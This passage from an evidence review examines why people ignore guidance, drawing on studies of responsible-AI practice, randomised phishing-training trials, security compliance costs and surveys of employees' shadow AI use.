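Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI, and these point to a similar pattern. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In more recent studies, even practitioners without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered.

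Company documents probably help make practitioners aware of the subject. In several interview studies, practitioners said they realised it was important when their employer introduced an internal policy. Europeans more often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which isn't written guidance because it carries penalties.

Practitioners' skills have not kept up with their awareness of responsible AI. More than 120 of the studies report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise for it. In one, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their model, then tried to use the results to show that it was fair. In another, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. Deleting the column rarely works, because a model can often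 infer sex from other data, and it also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. These people had accepted the advice and were trying to follow it, so another statement of principles would not have helped them.

More than 120 studies describe companies that give responsible AI work lower priority than building and releasing products, which leaves it short of staff and time. More than 100 found the available guidance and tools too general for the job. A survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines big technology companies publish, largely because the advice didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

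These totals count the studies in which a problem came up. They don't show how many practitioners have the problem, or how much better they would do without it. Most of the evidence comes from interviews rather than experiments, and the interview studies averaged 27 people each. In an interview, an engineer who hasn't tested a model for bias may prefer to blame a lack of support rather than a lack of interest. Nearly all the evidence of rising awareness compares different people at different times. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most did not focus on generative AI.

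### Stories about one's own model

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in a workplace and then tested a remedy. They began by helping a technology organisation improve its templates and checklists. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on 11 meetings and four working sessions, took more than 50 pages of notes and interviewed five members of staff.

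The organisation had done most of what a publisher of guidance might be advised to do. Its governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, run training and coached data scientists in person, but the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and filled in only the part that helped with her immediate task. One team completed the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the researchers attended. When they asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns, the data scientist replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

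Awareness was high, and help was available to anyone who lacked the skill, but the data scientists weren't convinced that the advice applied to them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible because it concentrates on race and gender, so people whose models involve neither may conclude that they have nothing to worry about. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers couldn't record the meetings or see what people did between them.

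Their remedy was a "sticky story", a short account of how the practitioner's own system might hurt somebody. A language model writes the story from a description of the system, over several rounds meant to make the harms more concrete, severe and unexpected. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one disabled employee who depends on it is eventually trapped for hours.

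To test the stories, Nahar and colleagues needed people who weren't already keen on responsible AI, so they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning models in general. The 29 participants whose results they analysed each worked through two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment form, listing ways a project of their own might cause harm. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either two sticky stories or two plain ones of similar length, which the language model had written from a single simple prompt.

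| Measure (average per person) | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with plain ones. Nahar and colleagues' introduction gives the difference as ten times, but that can only refer to the increase from the first task. The sticky-story group had been quicker on the first task, before anyone saw a story, which makes its increase look larger. The difference remained large and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this.

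Participants also thought aloud, and the researchers coded what they said. Of the 17 who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had read sticky stories. One participant at first dismissed responsible AI (RAI), saying that the potential for harm in his field, code generation, was very low. After reading the stories, he accepted that a model might work less well for projects written in languages other than English, and said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI." The five participants who were already committed to responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story.

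The comparison between the two kinds of story is sound, because participants were assigned to them at random. The comparison between stories and no stories is weaker, because the task without stories always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second. Time is also an ambiguous measure, because confused people are slow too. Some of the extra harm categories counted may have come straight from the sticky stories, because the researchers drew on the same published list of harm types to generate those stories and to classify the harms that participants wrote down.

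All of these measures describe one supervised session of about an hour. Nobody observed whether participants later changed a model, a dataset or a decision. Two months afterwards, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or tightening the checks on labelled data. The three who had read plain stories reported little or nothing. But people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked what they said. The experiment shows that a story about a practitioner's own project can make them take the question seriously for a quarter of an hour. In Pathman's terms, that is progress towards agreement, which comes before adoption and adherence.

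### Matching the remedy to the barrier

Sticky stories are an example of tailoring, in which researchers find out what is stopping people and choose a remedy that fits. Mickan and colleagues recommended the same approach for clinical guidelines. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice*, a Cochrane review updated in February 2026, covers 79 randomised trials of tailoring among health professionals, 52 of them added since the 2015 edition.

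In the 23 trials the reviewers could pool, tailored strategies worked better than untailored ones, with an odds ratio of 1.49 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.75). If 34% of doctors would follow a recommendation under an untailored strategy, about 43% would under a tailored one. The reviewers call this a slight improvement and rate the evidence as moderately certain because results varied widely between trials. The gain is still about twice that typically seen with printed materials, although the two figures come from different sets of trials.

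Tailored strategies had an odds ratio of 1.34 against no strategy in 24 other trials. This is lower than the 1.49 against ordinary strategies, although tailoring should have a larger advantage over no strategy. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The trials against ordinary strategies were also smaller, with about 110 participants each compared with about 340, which may have inflated their results. The true odds ratio for tailored over ordinary strategies may therefore be below 1.49.

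Finding out what is wrong helps so little partly because even a remedy that fits one step perfectly leaves the losses at the other steps. Tackling several barriers at once doesn't always solve this. *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, a review of ways to keep doctors up to date, describes a trial that combined visits to practices, direct distribution of the guideline, feedback on performance and computer reminders. Compared with ordinary distribution, the package significantly improved only one of the trial's primary outcomes, the prescribing of one type of blood pressure drug.

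The diagnosis may also be wrong. Most of the surveys Cabana and colleagues found had looked for a single barrier, and people are not always good at explaining their own habits. Coworkers can also have different reasons for ignoring the same rule. Nahar and colleagues sorted their 29 participants into five groups, from those who rejected responsible AI outright to those who already campaigned for it. A strategy designed for the most common group will not address the other groups' reasons.

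Untailored strategies are also harder to beat than the name suggests, because an experienced trainer already knows that staff are busy and forms are too long, and will plan for that without a survey. A formal diagnosis is useful only for what it adds to the trainer's guess. It would probably have helped a good deal at the organisation Nahar and colleagues studied, where the governance team kept improving its instructions for people who thought the instructions were meant for somebody else.

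People can understand a problem and still be unable to fix it. The Khartoum doctors knew that patients were pressuring them and that they lacked resources, and no leaflet or training course could have removed either problem. Similarly, a story may convince a data scientist that her model could hurt someone, but she still needs permission to delay the release while she fixes it.

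## What security awareness training changes

Unlike publishers of guidance, who can't make anyone read it, employers can require their staff to take a course and then test whether it worked. Many do both to protect against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. The experiments below involved hospital, university and office staff reading their email, and none tested training in AI use.

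Staff usually get two kinds of security training. Annual awareness training is a compulsory online course on general security, typically made up of videos and quizzes. In embedded phishing training, the employer sends staff imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. The idea is that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

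### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied both kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months in 2023, the trial sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees.

The medical centre randomly assigned its staff to five groups of roughly 3,950 people. In the control group, anyone who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked saw a lesson, either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each format had a generic version and one based on the email that had just fooled the person. Everyone received one email a month from a set of ten lures, such as a parking fine or a shared document. The order varied from person to person within each group, so that a run of easy emails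 would not be mistaken for learning.

Ho and colleagues had no control group for the annual course because everyone had to take it, so they compared people who had taken it recently with people who had taken it long ago. Time since the course had no significant effect on clicking, with an odds ratio of 0.998 for each extra 30 days. If the course had a benefit that wore off, people who had just taken it should have clicked less. A permanent effect would also explain this result, and the trial can't rule that out, but the researchers think it unlikely because earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months.

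Embedded training helped only slightly. Averaged over the ten lures, just under 14% of the control group clicked, and the rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjustment for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, the odds ratio was 0.905, which is a drop of a little over one point from a starting rate of 14%. The effect is statistically significant, so it is probably real, but the choice of lure affected the click rate far more.

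| Lure | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

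Across all staff, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the password email to 30.8% for the vacation policy email. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90% even if staff had learned nothing. Without a control group, the employer could easily mistake the effect of changing the email for an effect of the training.

### How few people the lessons reach

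Embedded training teaches only the people who click on a simulated phishing email. In a typical month about 10% of staff clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson, including many who would click later. By the end of the trial, 56% of staff had fallen for at least one email, and hundreds of people who avoided the first seven fell for the eighth.

Over half of the lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds, and the recorded time was zero in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format. Some of those zeros may come from browsers that block the timing script. Staff clicked the button at the end to complete the lesson in only 24% of sessions. They completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones, so they weren't simply tired of repeated lessons. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to the task they were trying to do, and that a lesson takes time away from that task.

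Suppose an employer with 10,000 staff sends out a typical test phishing email. About 1,000 people click, and 240 of them finish the lesson. Suppose also that finishing makes a person 19% less likely to click next time, the most favourable figure in the trial. Even if those 240 people are twice as likely to click as the average employee, the lesson would reduce their clicks on the next email from about 48 to about 39, which is nine fewer out of roughly 1,000 across the whole staff.

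More rounds reach more people, but slowly. Over the eight months, the nearly 16,000 staff in the four trained groups failed 15,332 times and completed about 3,700 lessons. Even if each lesson was completed by a different person, fewer than a quarter of the staff finished one.

### Does finishing a lesson help?

People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received interactive lessons but didn't finish one. The medical centre assigned people to formats at random, but people decided whether to finish. People who answered every question after an embarrassing mistake may have been more careful than their colleagues to begin with, in which case the lesson explains little of the difference.

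Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If careful people were more likely to finish lessons, people who finished a static lesson should have done better afterwards than people who closed it, but they did no better (odds ratio 1.059, with an interval that includes 1). The argument is reasonable, but different kinds of people probably finish the two formats. People completed 33% of the generic static lessons and only 16% of the generic interactive ones, where they had to answer every question to finish. Finishing an interactive lesson may therefore be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

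Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later phishing test. This could be self-selection, because only people who keep failing the tests can complete several lessons. However, the researchers adjusted for earlier failures and did not see the same pattern with interactive lessons.

Comparing the groups as the medical centre assigned them avoids the problem. Averaged over the ten lures, the interactive groups failed 11.9% and 12.1% of the time, and the static groups 12.0% and 12.2%. But so few people finished their lessons that a real benefit from the interactive ones would hardly show up in these averages.

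A trial in which everyone finishes the training is a better test of it. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned staff at an American financial technology firm to a video course with a quiz, the same course plus interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. The 12,511 people they analysed had all completed their part, and each received one imitation phishing email within the next three months. The click rate was 10.6% after the videos, 10.4% after the videos and exercises, and 9.8% with no training, and none of the differences was significant.

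Low completion rates can't explain this result, and the interactive exercises had no clear advantage when people couldn't opt out. But the firm had to train most of its staff for compliance reasons, so the untrained group had only 462 people. That makes the margin of error nearly 3 points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a gain as small as the one in San Diego.

Training may also have helped with difficult emails. Rozema and Davis graded their phishing emails by difficulty and found click rates of 7.0% for easy ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training seemed to raise clicks on easy emails and lower them on hard ones, a difference of 9 to 10 points between the two effects. This evidence is weak because probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email.

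### Lessons and reminders

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had already run a trial in which training appeared to do harm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), they worked with a large company to send eight imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a lesson page if they fell for an email, and could close it unread. This half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, on roughly 4.6% of emails, compared with 3.7% for the other half.

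The researchers suspect the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so the percentages are rough.

Warnings worked much better in the same trial. Some staff saw a short notice above the imitation email warning that it looked suspicious. They clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in an equally large group without warnings. A longer notice that listed the reasons was not significantly better. The company put these notices only on its imitation emails, so staff may have learned that a notice meant a test.

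In a second experiment, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tested which part of embedded training has an effect. They sent three imitation phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who failed saw a lesson page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Those in the control group were not even told that they had failed.

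| After a failure | People who failed at least once | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Lesson page and warning email | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Both the lesson and the warning email did significantly better than sending nothing. The warning email, which taught nothing about spotting phishing, did as well as the lesson at preventing dangerous actions and better at preventing clicks. The numbers are small, though. The 7.9% in the control group is about ten people, and the 0.7% in the lesson group is one person.

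Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from reminding people that phishing exists. They interviewed 25 employees, and almost none of those who had seen the lesson page had read it. One closed it "as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test". The few who did read it said they already knew the rules but had trouble paying attention with a full inbox. Compulsory training after a second failure made no significant difference either, though few people got that far. Nor did the promise of a box of chocolates for reporting suspicious emails. However, the experiment didn't test a reminder alone, because the warning email also contained a threat and the manager saw it.

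If phishing is mainly a problem of attention, the results probably carry over better to some AI rules than to others. Checking a chatbot's summaries for mistakes is similar to spotting phishing in a full inbox, because most of the material is fine and the bad items look like the rest. But an employee who pastes client data into a public chatbot does so deliberately, and a lesson could at least tell them that it is against the rules. Nobody in these trials faced a choice of that kind, so this is a guess.

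### Laboratory results and how long they last

Earlier research was much more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a large body of studies, many of them in laboratories with university students, in which people scored higher on security quizzes after training or became better at telling real emails from fake ones. These volunteers paid attention to the material, in one study for 15 minutes, whereas the typical session in San Diego lasted 10 seconds or less. People sorting emails in a laboratory also know that some are fake, so the task tests whether they can spot phishing when they are looking for it, which they usually aren't at work.

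*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) found the same gap when it pooled 69 studies. It measured effects as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). For knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, d was 1.02, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, d was 0.36, which would put them ahead of about 64%.

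The estimated effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.80. Prümmer and colleagues take this to show that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour, but the interval is also compatible with a fairly large effect. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, the same team's summary on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, explains that the 0.36 comes from studies that compared separate groups of people, and that some of the behaviour studies relied on what participants said they did. The team found no significant difference between games, presentations, discussions and other training methods.

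The effects of training also fade with time. In studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, quiz scores returned to their starting level within four to five months, and in one case within a month. Lain and colleagues cite estimates that the effect of phishing exercises lasts 10 to 30 days, and suggest that people lose their alertness, not their knowledge. This could explain why their two trials disagree. In the first, staff received eight emails over 15 months, so any alertness had probably worn off before the next one arrived. In the second, the emails came about two weeks apart. If alertness lasts a month, an annual course would keep people alert for at most a twelfth of the year. In San Diego, even people who had taken the course in the previous 30 days clicked on phishing emails as often as everyone else.

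### The case for training

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), the most favourable recent study, followed more than 1,300 employees through 2024 at 20 companies owned by one European group. Staff who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the courses began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

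The study had no untrained group, and the lures varied from month to month. 36% of recipients fell for one lure and nobody fell for two others, so a change in the mix could produce a fall of this size. Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again, and credit the feedback. But the average failure rate was 5.1%, and each person received about ten emails. At that rate, someone who fails halfway through the year and receives five more emails has a 77% chance of not failing again, even without training.

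They also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. This is what one would expect if training helped the other employees, but newcomers also don't yet know what a normal company email looks like. Two company-wide awareness sessions, in June and October, had no significant short-term effect.

Training companies report larger gains. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* gives figures from KnowBe4, which supplied the annual course in San Diego. According to the company, on average about a third of an organisation's staff are likely to fall for phishing before training, and 19% after three months of it. KnowBe4 sells the training, and its before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the one by Tóth and colleagues. Proofpoint, whose lesson pages the San Diego trial used, called that trial's results predictable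 from research on learning and offered advice on doing better. Proofpoint also has a commercial interest, but it explained the results instead of disputing them.

Employers' own records can also mislead them into thinking that lessons backfire. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) tracked 19,341 university staff through 17 imitation phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email, and so seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't clicked. Much of that gap exists because some people are more prone to clicking. After adjusting for this and for earlier behaviour, the researchers estimated that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the lesson's effect from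 the click's, but the two together didn't make people safer.

The design of the lesson seemed to matter. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or that urged readers to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. Each campaign paired one email with one page, so these comparisons rest on 17 pairs, and some of the differences may be due to the emails. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people may become bolder after making a mistake without consequences. This would fit what some Zurich employees said, that the lesson page made them feel safe.

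## Time, incentives and workarounds

The researchers who ran the San Diego phishing trial thought staff closed the lessons early because the lessons took time from their work. Following written guidance takes time too. People have to read the document, check a chatbot's answer or wait for approval, and their employer usually still expects the same amount of work. Someone who ignores guidance may have reasonably decided that following it isn't worth the time.

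### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on what they personally expected to gain or lose. The researchers concluded that people follow security rules up to a certain point, after which compliance declines, and they call this limited willingness the compliance budget.

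A budget of this kind would explain why people ignore even quick and sensible rules. Suppose an accountant has spent her morning resetting an expired password, waiting for a slow secure connection and asking permission to open a client's file. In the afternoon she is supposed to record her use of a chatbot in a register, which takes 20 seconds. She skips it because the other rules have used up her patience, and her employer may wrongly blame the AI policy.

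If staff have a limited compliance budget, each new rule may reduce compliance with older ones. Beautement and colleagues advise organisations to use the budget on the rules that matter most. They also think organisations can shift the point at which staff stop complying if they understand how staff make these decisions. But 17 interviews can only show how people explain their choices, not how large anyone's budget is or whether it runs out as the metaphor suggests.

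### Herley's argument

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that computer users are rational to reject most security advice. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in effort every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposes that advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

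where Δp is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. He thinks security experts usually apply a much easier test, which is whether the advice reduces the risk at all.

His main example is the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites. He estimates that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year and supposes that each victim loses 10 hours, or 600 minutes, sorting it out. The average loss is 0.0037 × 600, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. If users spend a minute a day reading addresses, that adds up to 365 minutes a year. Even if the advice prevented all phishing, following it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved.

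To break even, advice that removes the risk completely would have to take less than 0.36 seconds a day, and advice that halves the risk would have to take less than 0.18 seconds. Herley mistakenly gives 0.36 seconds as the limit for advice that halves the risk.

Herley reaches a similar result when he puts a dollar value on users' time. He valued the time of about 180 million American adults online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them was worth $15.9 billion a year, while direct losses to phishing were about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per person. Banks generally refunded stolen money, so most users didn't bear even that loss.

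The argument doesn't depend on the assumption that checking addresses takes a minute a day. At two seconds a day, it would still take 12 minutes a year, more than five times the average loss. The ten-hour loss matters more, because Herley's calculation covers people looking after their own accounts, and an employee who gives away a work password may cause a far larger loss. People also sensibly pay more than their average loss to avoid a rare disaster, which is why they buy insurance.

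Herley's numbers show that following the advice wasn't worth the effort, but not that users rejected it for that reason. Users who had never read the advice would have behaved the same way, and the surveys of doctors found that many hadn't read their guidelines. He also complains that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed, which makes it hard for both users and experts to judge the risk.

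His conclusions are milder than his title. He thinks most security advice has some benefit, and he notes that users should not take the paper as encouragement to ignore the advice. He recommends that publishers find out how often each kind of harm happens, withdraw outdated advice, rank the rest by importance and aim it at the people most at risk. At the time, the US government's computer emergency team offered 51 security tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

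### What a minute a day costs an employer

The same arithmetic works for an AI rule. Suppose an organisation of 10,000 people requires everyone to record their chatbot use, and this takes each person one minute a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to 2.5 million minutes, or about 41,700 hours. This is the work of about 21 full-time employees, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, the rule costs about $2.1 million a year.

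The rule is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much harm, and the number of incidents it must prevent depends on how much harm each one causes.

| Cost of one incident | Incidents the rule must prevent to repay its cost |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 208 a year |
| $1 million | About 2 a year |
| $5 million | 1 every 2.4 years |
| $50 million | 1 every 24 years |

If the rule is meant to stop small mistakes, it has to stop four a week, and an employer could probably tell whether it does. If it is meant to prevent a catastrophic leak, it only has to prevent one every 24 years, which nobody could observe. The security team can keep believing the rule is essential while the staff believe it is pointless, and neither will see evidence against their view.

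The rule is much easier to justify if it applies to fewer people. If only 500 of the 10,000 staff handle client data, and only they have to keep the register, the time needed falls to about 2,100 hours a year, or one full-time job. The rule would then pay for itself by preventing one $5 million leak every 48 years.

These figures assume that people would otherwise have spent the minute working, which isn't always true. They also depend on whose losses the employer counts. If a leak costs the employer $1 million and its clients $4 million, a rule that prevents one leak every two years loses the employer money but is worthwhile overall.

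### Deadlines and who bears the harm

AI guidance often protects someone other than the person who follows it. Suppose a chatbot saves a manager 20 minutes on a report about a job applicant, and checking the report takes 15 minutes. A manager who checks it saves only five minutes, while the applicant is the one harmed by any mistake.

The users Herley described mostly risked their own time and money, so if the advice wasn't worth following for them, it wasn't worth following overall. With AI, ignoring a rule can be reasonable for the individual but harmful overall. In that case, the employer would do better to allow time for the check or stop rewarding people who skip it than to withdraw the rule.

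AI teams face this conflict when guidance competes with delivery dates. In the organisation Nahar and colleagues observed, project teams consistently treated responsible AI as a low risk compared with client deadlines. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them compulsory. A client will complain about a missed deadline within days, but people harmed by a biased model may never learn that the team skipped an assessment.

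The same pattern appears in other organisations. Nahar and colleagues cite several studies in which the fast pace of industry and its focus on profit discouraged practitioners from responsible AI work, and low priority was also among the most common complaints in Deng and colleagues' review.

Lack of time may be partly an excuse, though. Many of the data scientists Nahar and colleagues met believed that their models raised no ethical concerns, and people who believe that will put an ethics template below almost any other task. With a free afternoon, they might have worked on the model instead. To find out how much lack of time matters, researchers would have to give some teams extra time and see whether they used it for the assessment.

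Engineers who see a problem often lack the power to act on it. Nahar and colleagues cite a large body of research in which leaders resisted employees who argued for more responsible technology. An engineer can refuse to work on a feature, but the manager can usually give the work to somebody else, so refusing may do the engineer considerable harm and change nothing. Engineers who never objected may also overstate how little power they had.

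### Shadow security

When employees think they can't follow a security rule and still do their jobs, some devise their own precautions to replace it, usually without the security staff's knowledge. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) call these precautions shadow security in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*.

The researchers analysed 118 interviews, of about 50 minutes each, with employees of a multinational company in Britain and the United States. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But many of them also described breaking the rules:

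- 47 said that following the rules slowed down their work. One of them copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, because he had no encrypted one.
- 38 had made their own arrangements because IT support was slow. In one team, a new colleague got access to the systems about four months after joining, shortly before he left, and used other people's logins in the meantime.
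- 53 said security measures had blocked their work, and 43 had found ways round them. A colleague had taught one of them to have files sent under a different file type so that they would get through the filter.
- 37 wrote down passwords they rarely used, and then tried to keep the paper safe.

These counts are probably too low, because the interviewers asked about the policies in general and didn't press people to admit breaches. The participants were volunteers who had answered a company newsletter, and the head of information security had encouraged staff to take part. People who care about security were probably more likely to volunteer, so the finding that everyone understood its importance may not hold for the whole company.

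Telling the security team about an unworkable rule did not seem to help. Eight people felt that the company had ignored their reports, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve things. One had complained that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files, and said that staff could raise reservations but had to go ahead anyway. Nearly half of the participants (57) said they took in security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues. But none of the three managers interviewed had received security training, so practices could easily diverge between teams.

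Other interviews support the main finding. *Comply or die is dead* analysed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security policies and identified conflict with productive work as the main one. In a doctoral thesis, Kirlappos (2016) extended the research to 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses in two large organisations, and again found employees adapting official procedures they thought took too much time.

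### From shadow IT to shadow AI

Shadow IT is the use of software or devices that an employer hasn't approved. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, surveyed 450 employees of a large professional services firm in the Netherlands and interviewed 32. Nearly two thirds of the survey respondents had used self-installed applications in client projects, though the firm's policy forbade outside tools for business tasks. The firm let staff install extra software if they typed in a reason, which may have made the rule look optional.

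Many of the people interviewed knew that shadow IT was risky, and 23 mentioned data leaks. One said he had a good idea of what he should do, but "I do not always fully act like it". The most common reason for using unapproved tools, given by ten people, was that the approved ones lacked a feature. Eight mentioned habit. Staff could ask the firm to approve a tool but seldom did. One manager described asking as a negotiation he had to win, because a refusal might leave him unable to do the project.

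Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work outside, or against, the employer's rules. The largest survey of it is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study partly funded by the professional services firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, who were surveyed online between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School (2025).

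Employees who used AI answered a series of questions that began "At your work, how often have you…" on a scale from "never" to "very often".

| How often have you… | At least rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI tools without knowing whether it is allowed | 56% | 38% |
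| Seen or heard of people using AI tools inappropriately | 63% | 43% |

The report's headline figure, that almost half of employees break the rules, includes people who answered "rarely". Someone who did it once in two years counts the same as someone who does it every day. The figures also cover only employees who use AI, so the share of all employees who break the rules is lower. About 57% said they had done things that hide AI use, such as presenting AI-generated work as their own or avoiding telling people they had used AI.

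Rule-breaking was most common among people whose employer banned generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), at 67%. The rate was 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% among people who didn't know whether there was a policy, and 33% where there was none. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective.

The comparison can't show that, because the survey asked only people who used AI, which leaves out most of the people who obey a ban. For example, two firms might each have 1,000 staff. The first bans generative AI, and only 200 of its staff use any AI at work. The second allows it under a policy, and 700 use it. At the survey's rates, 134 people break the rules at the first firm (67% of users) and 392 at the second (56%). The numbers of users are invented, but bans do seem to stop some people. Among the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 14%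 said one reason was that AI tools weren't approved or allowed.

The gap between employers with and without a policy may have other explanations. People can't easily break a policy that doesn't exist, and people who have read one are better at recognising a breach. Employers may also write policies because their staff already use AI heavily or handle sensitive data.

The survey's self-reported figures could be too low or too high. Gillespie and colleagues think they may be too low, because people don't like to admit misconduct even in an anonymous survey. But some of the people who admitted uploading company information may have pasted in a published press release. Nobody compared the answers with computer logs or with employers' actual policies, and 19% of employees didn't know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI. The survey, now nearly two years old, is good evidence that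 many people in many countries believe they have broken AI rules, but weaker evidence of how often they do so or how much harm results.

### Carelessness and hidden risks

Some rule-breaking is complacency rather than a considered response to bad rules. Among the AI users in the survey, 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, 72% had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI, and 56% had made mistakes because of it. Saving effort is often the purpose of the tool, but relying on unchecked output that turns out to be wrong is harder to defend. Pressure explains some of this. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and employees who felt more strain at work used AI more complacently. The correlation was 0.31, so strain accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complacent use.

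Employees also weigh the pros and cons based on what they can see. The man who deleted the files from his memory stick believed he had made it safe, but deleted files are often recoverable. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that shadow security gives staff this kind of false confidence because they don't know all the organisation's risks. The same could happen with AI when an employee removes a client's name before pasting a contract into a chatbot. This is a sensible precaution, but the remaining details may still identify the client.

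Other workarounds move the risk to somebody else. Eight of the 32 people interviewed at the Dutch firm did this with unapproved software, typically by working on a client's laptop or using a client's licences. This protected the firm, and the client may have been happy with the arrangement, but it did not make the software any safer.

### Supplying a tool that works

Kirlappos and colleagues argue that employers should use workarounds to learn which rules don't fit the work, and involve staff in designing better rules. Their interviews offer some support, as nineteen people said they behaved securely when it took little effort or was part of something they already did. One worked in an office that was introducing shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out overnight because someone else might use the desk the next day.

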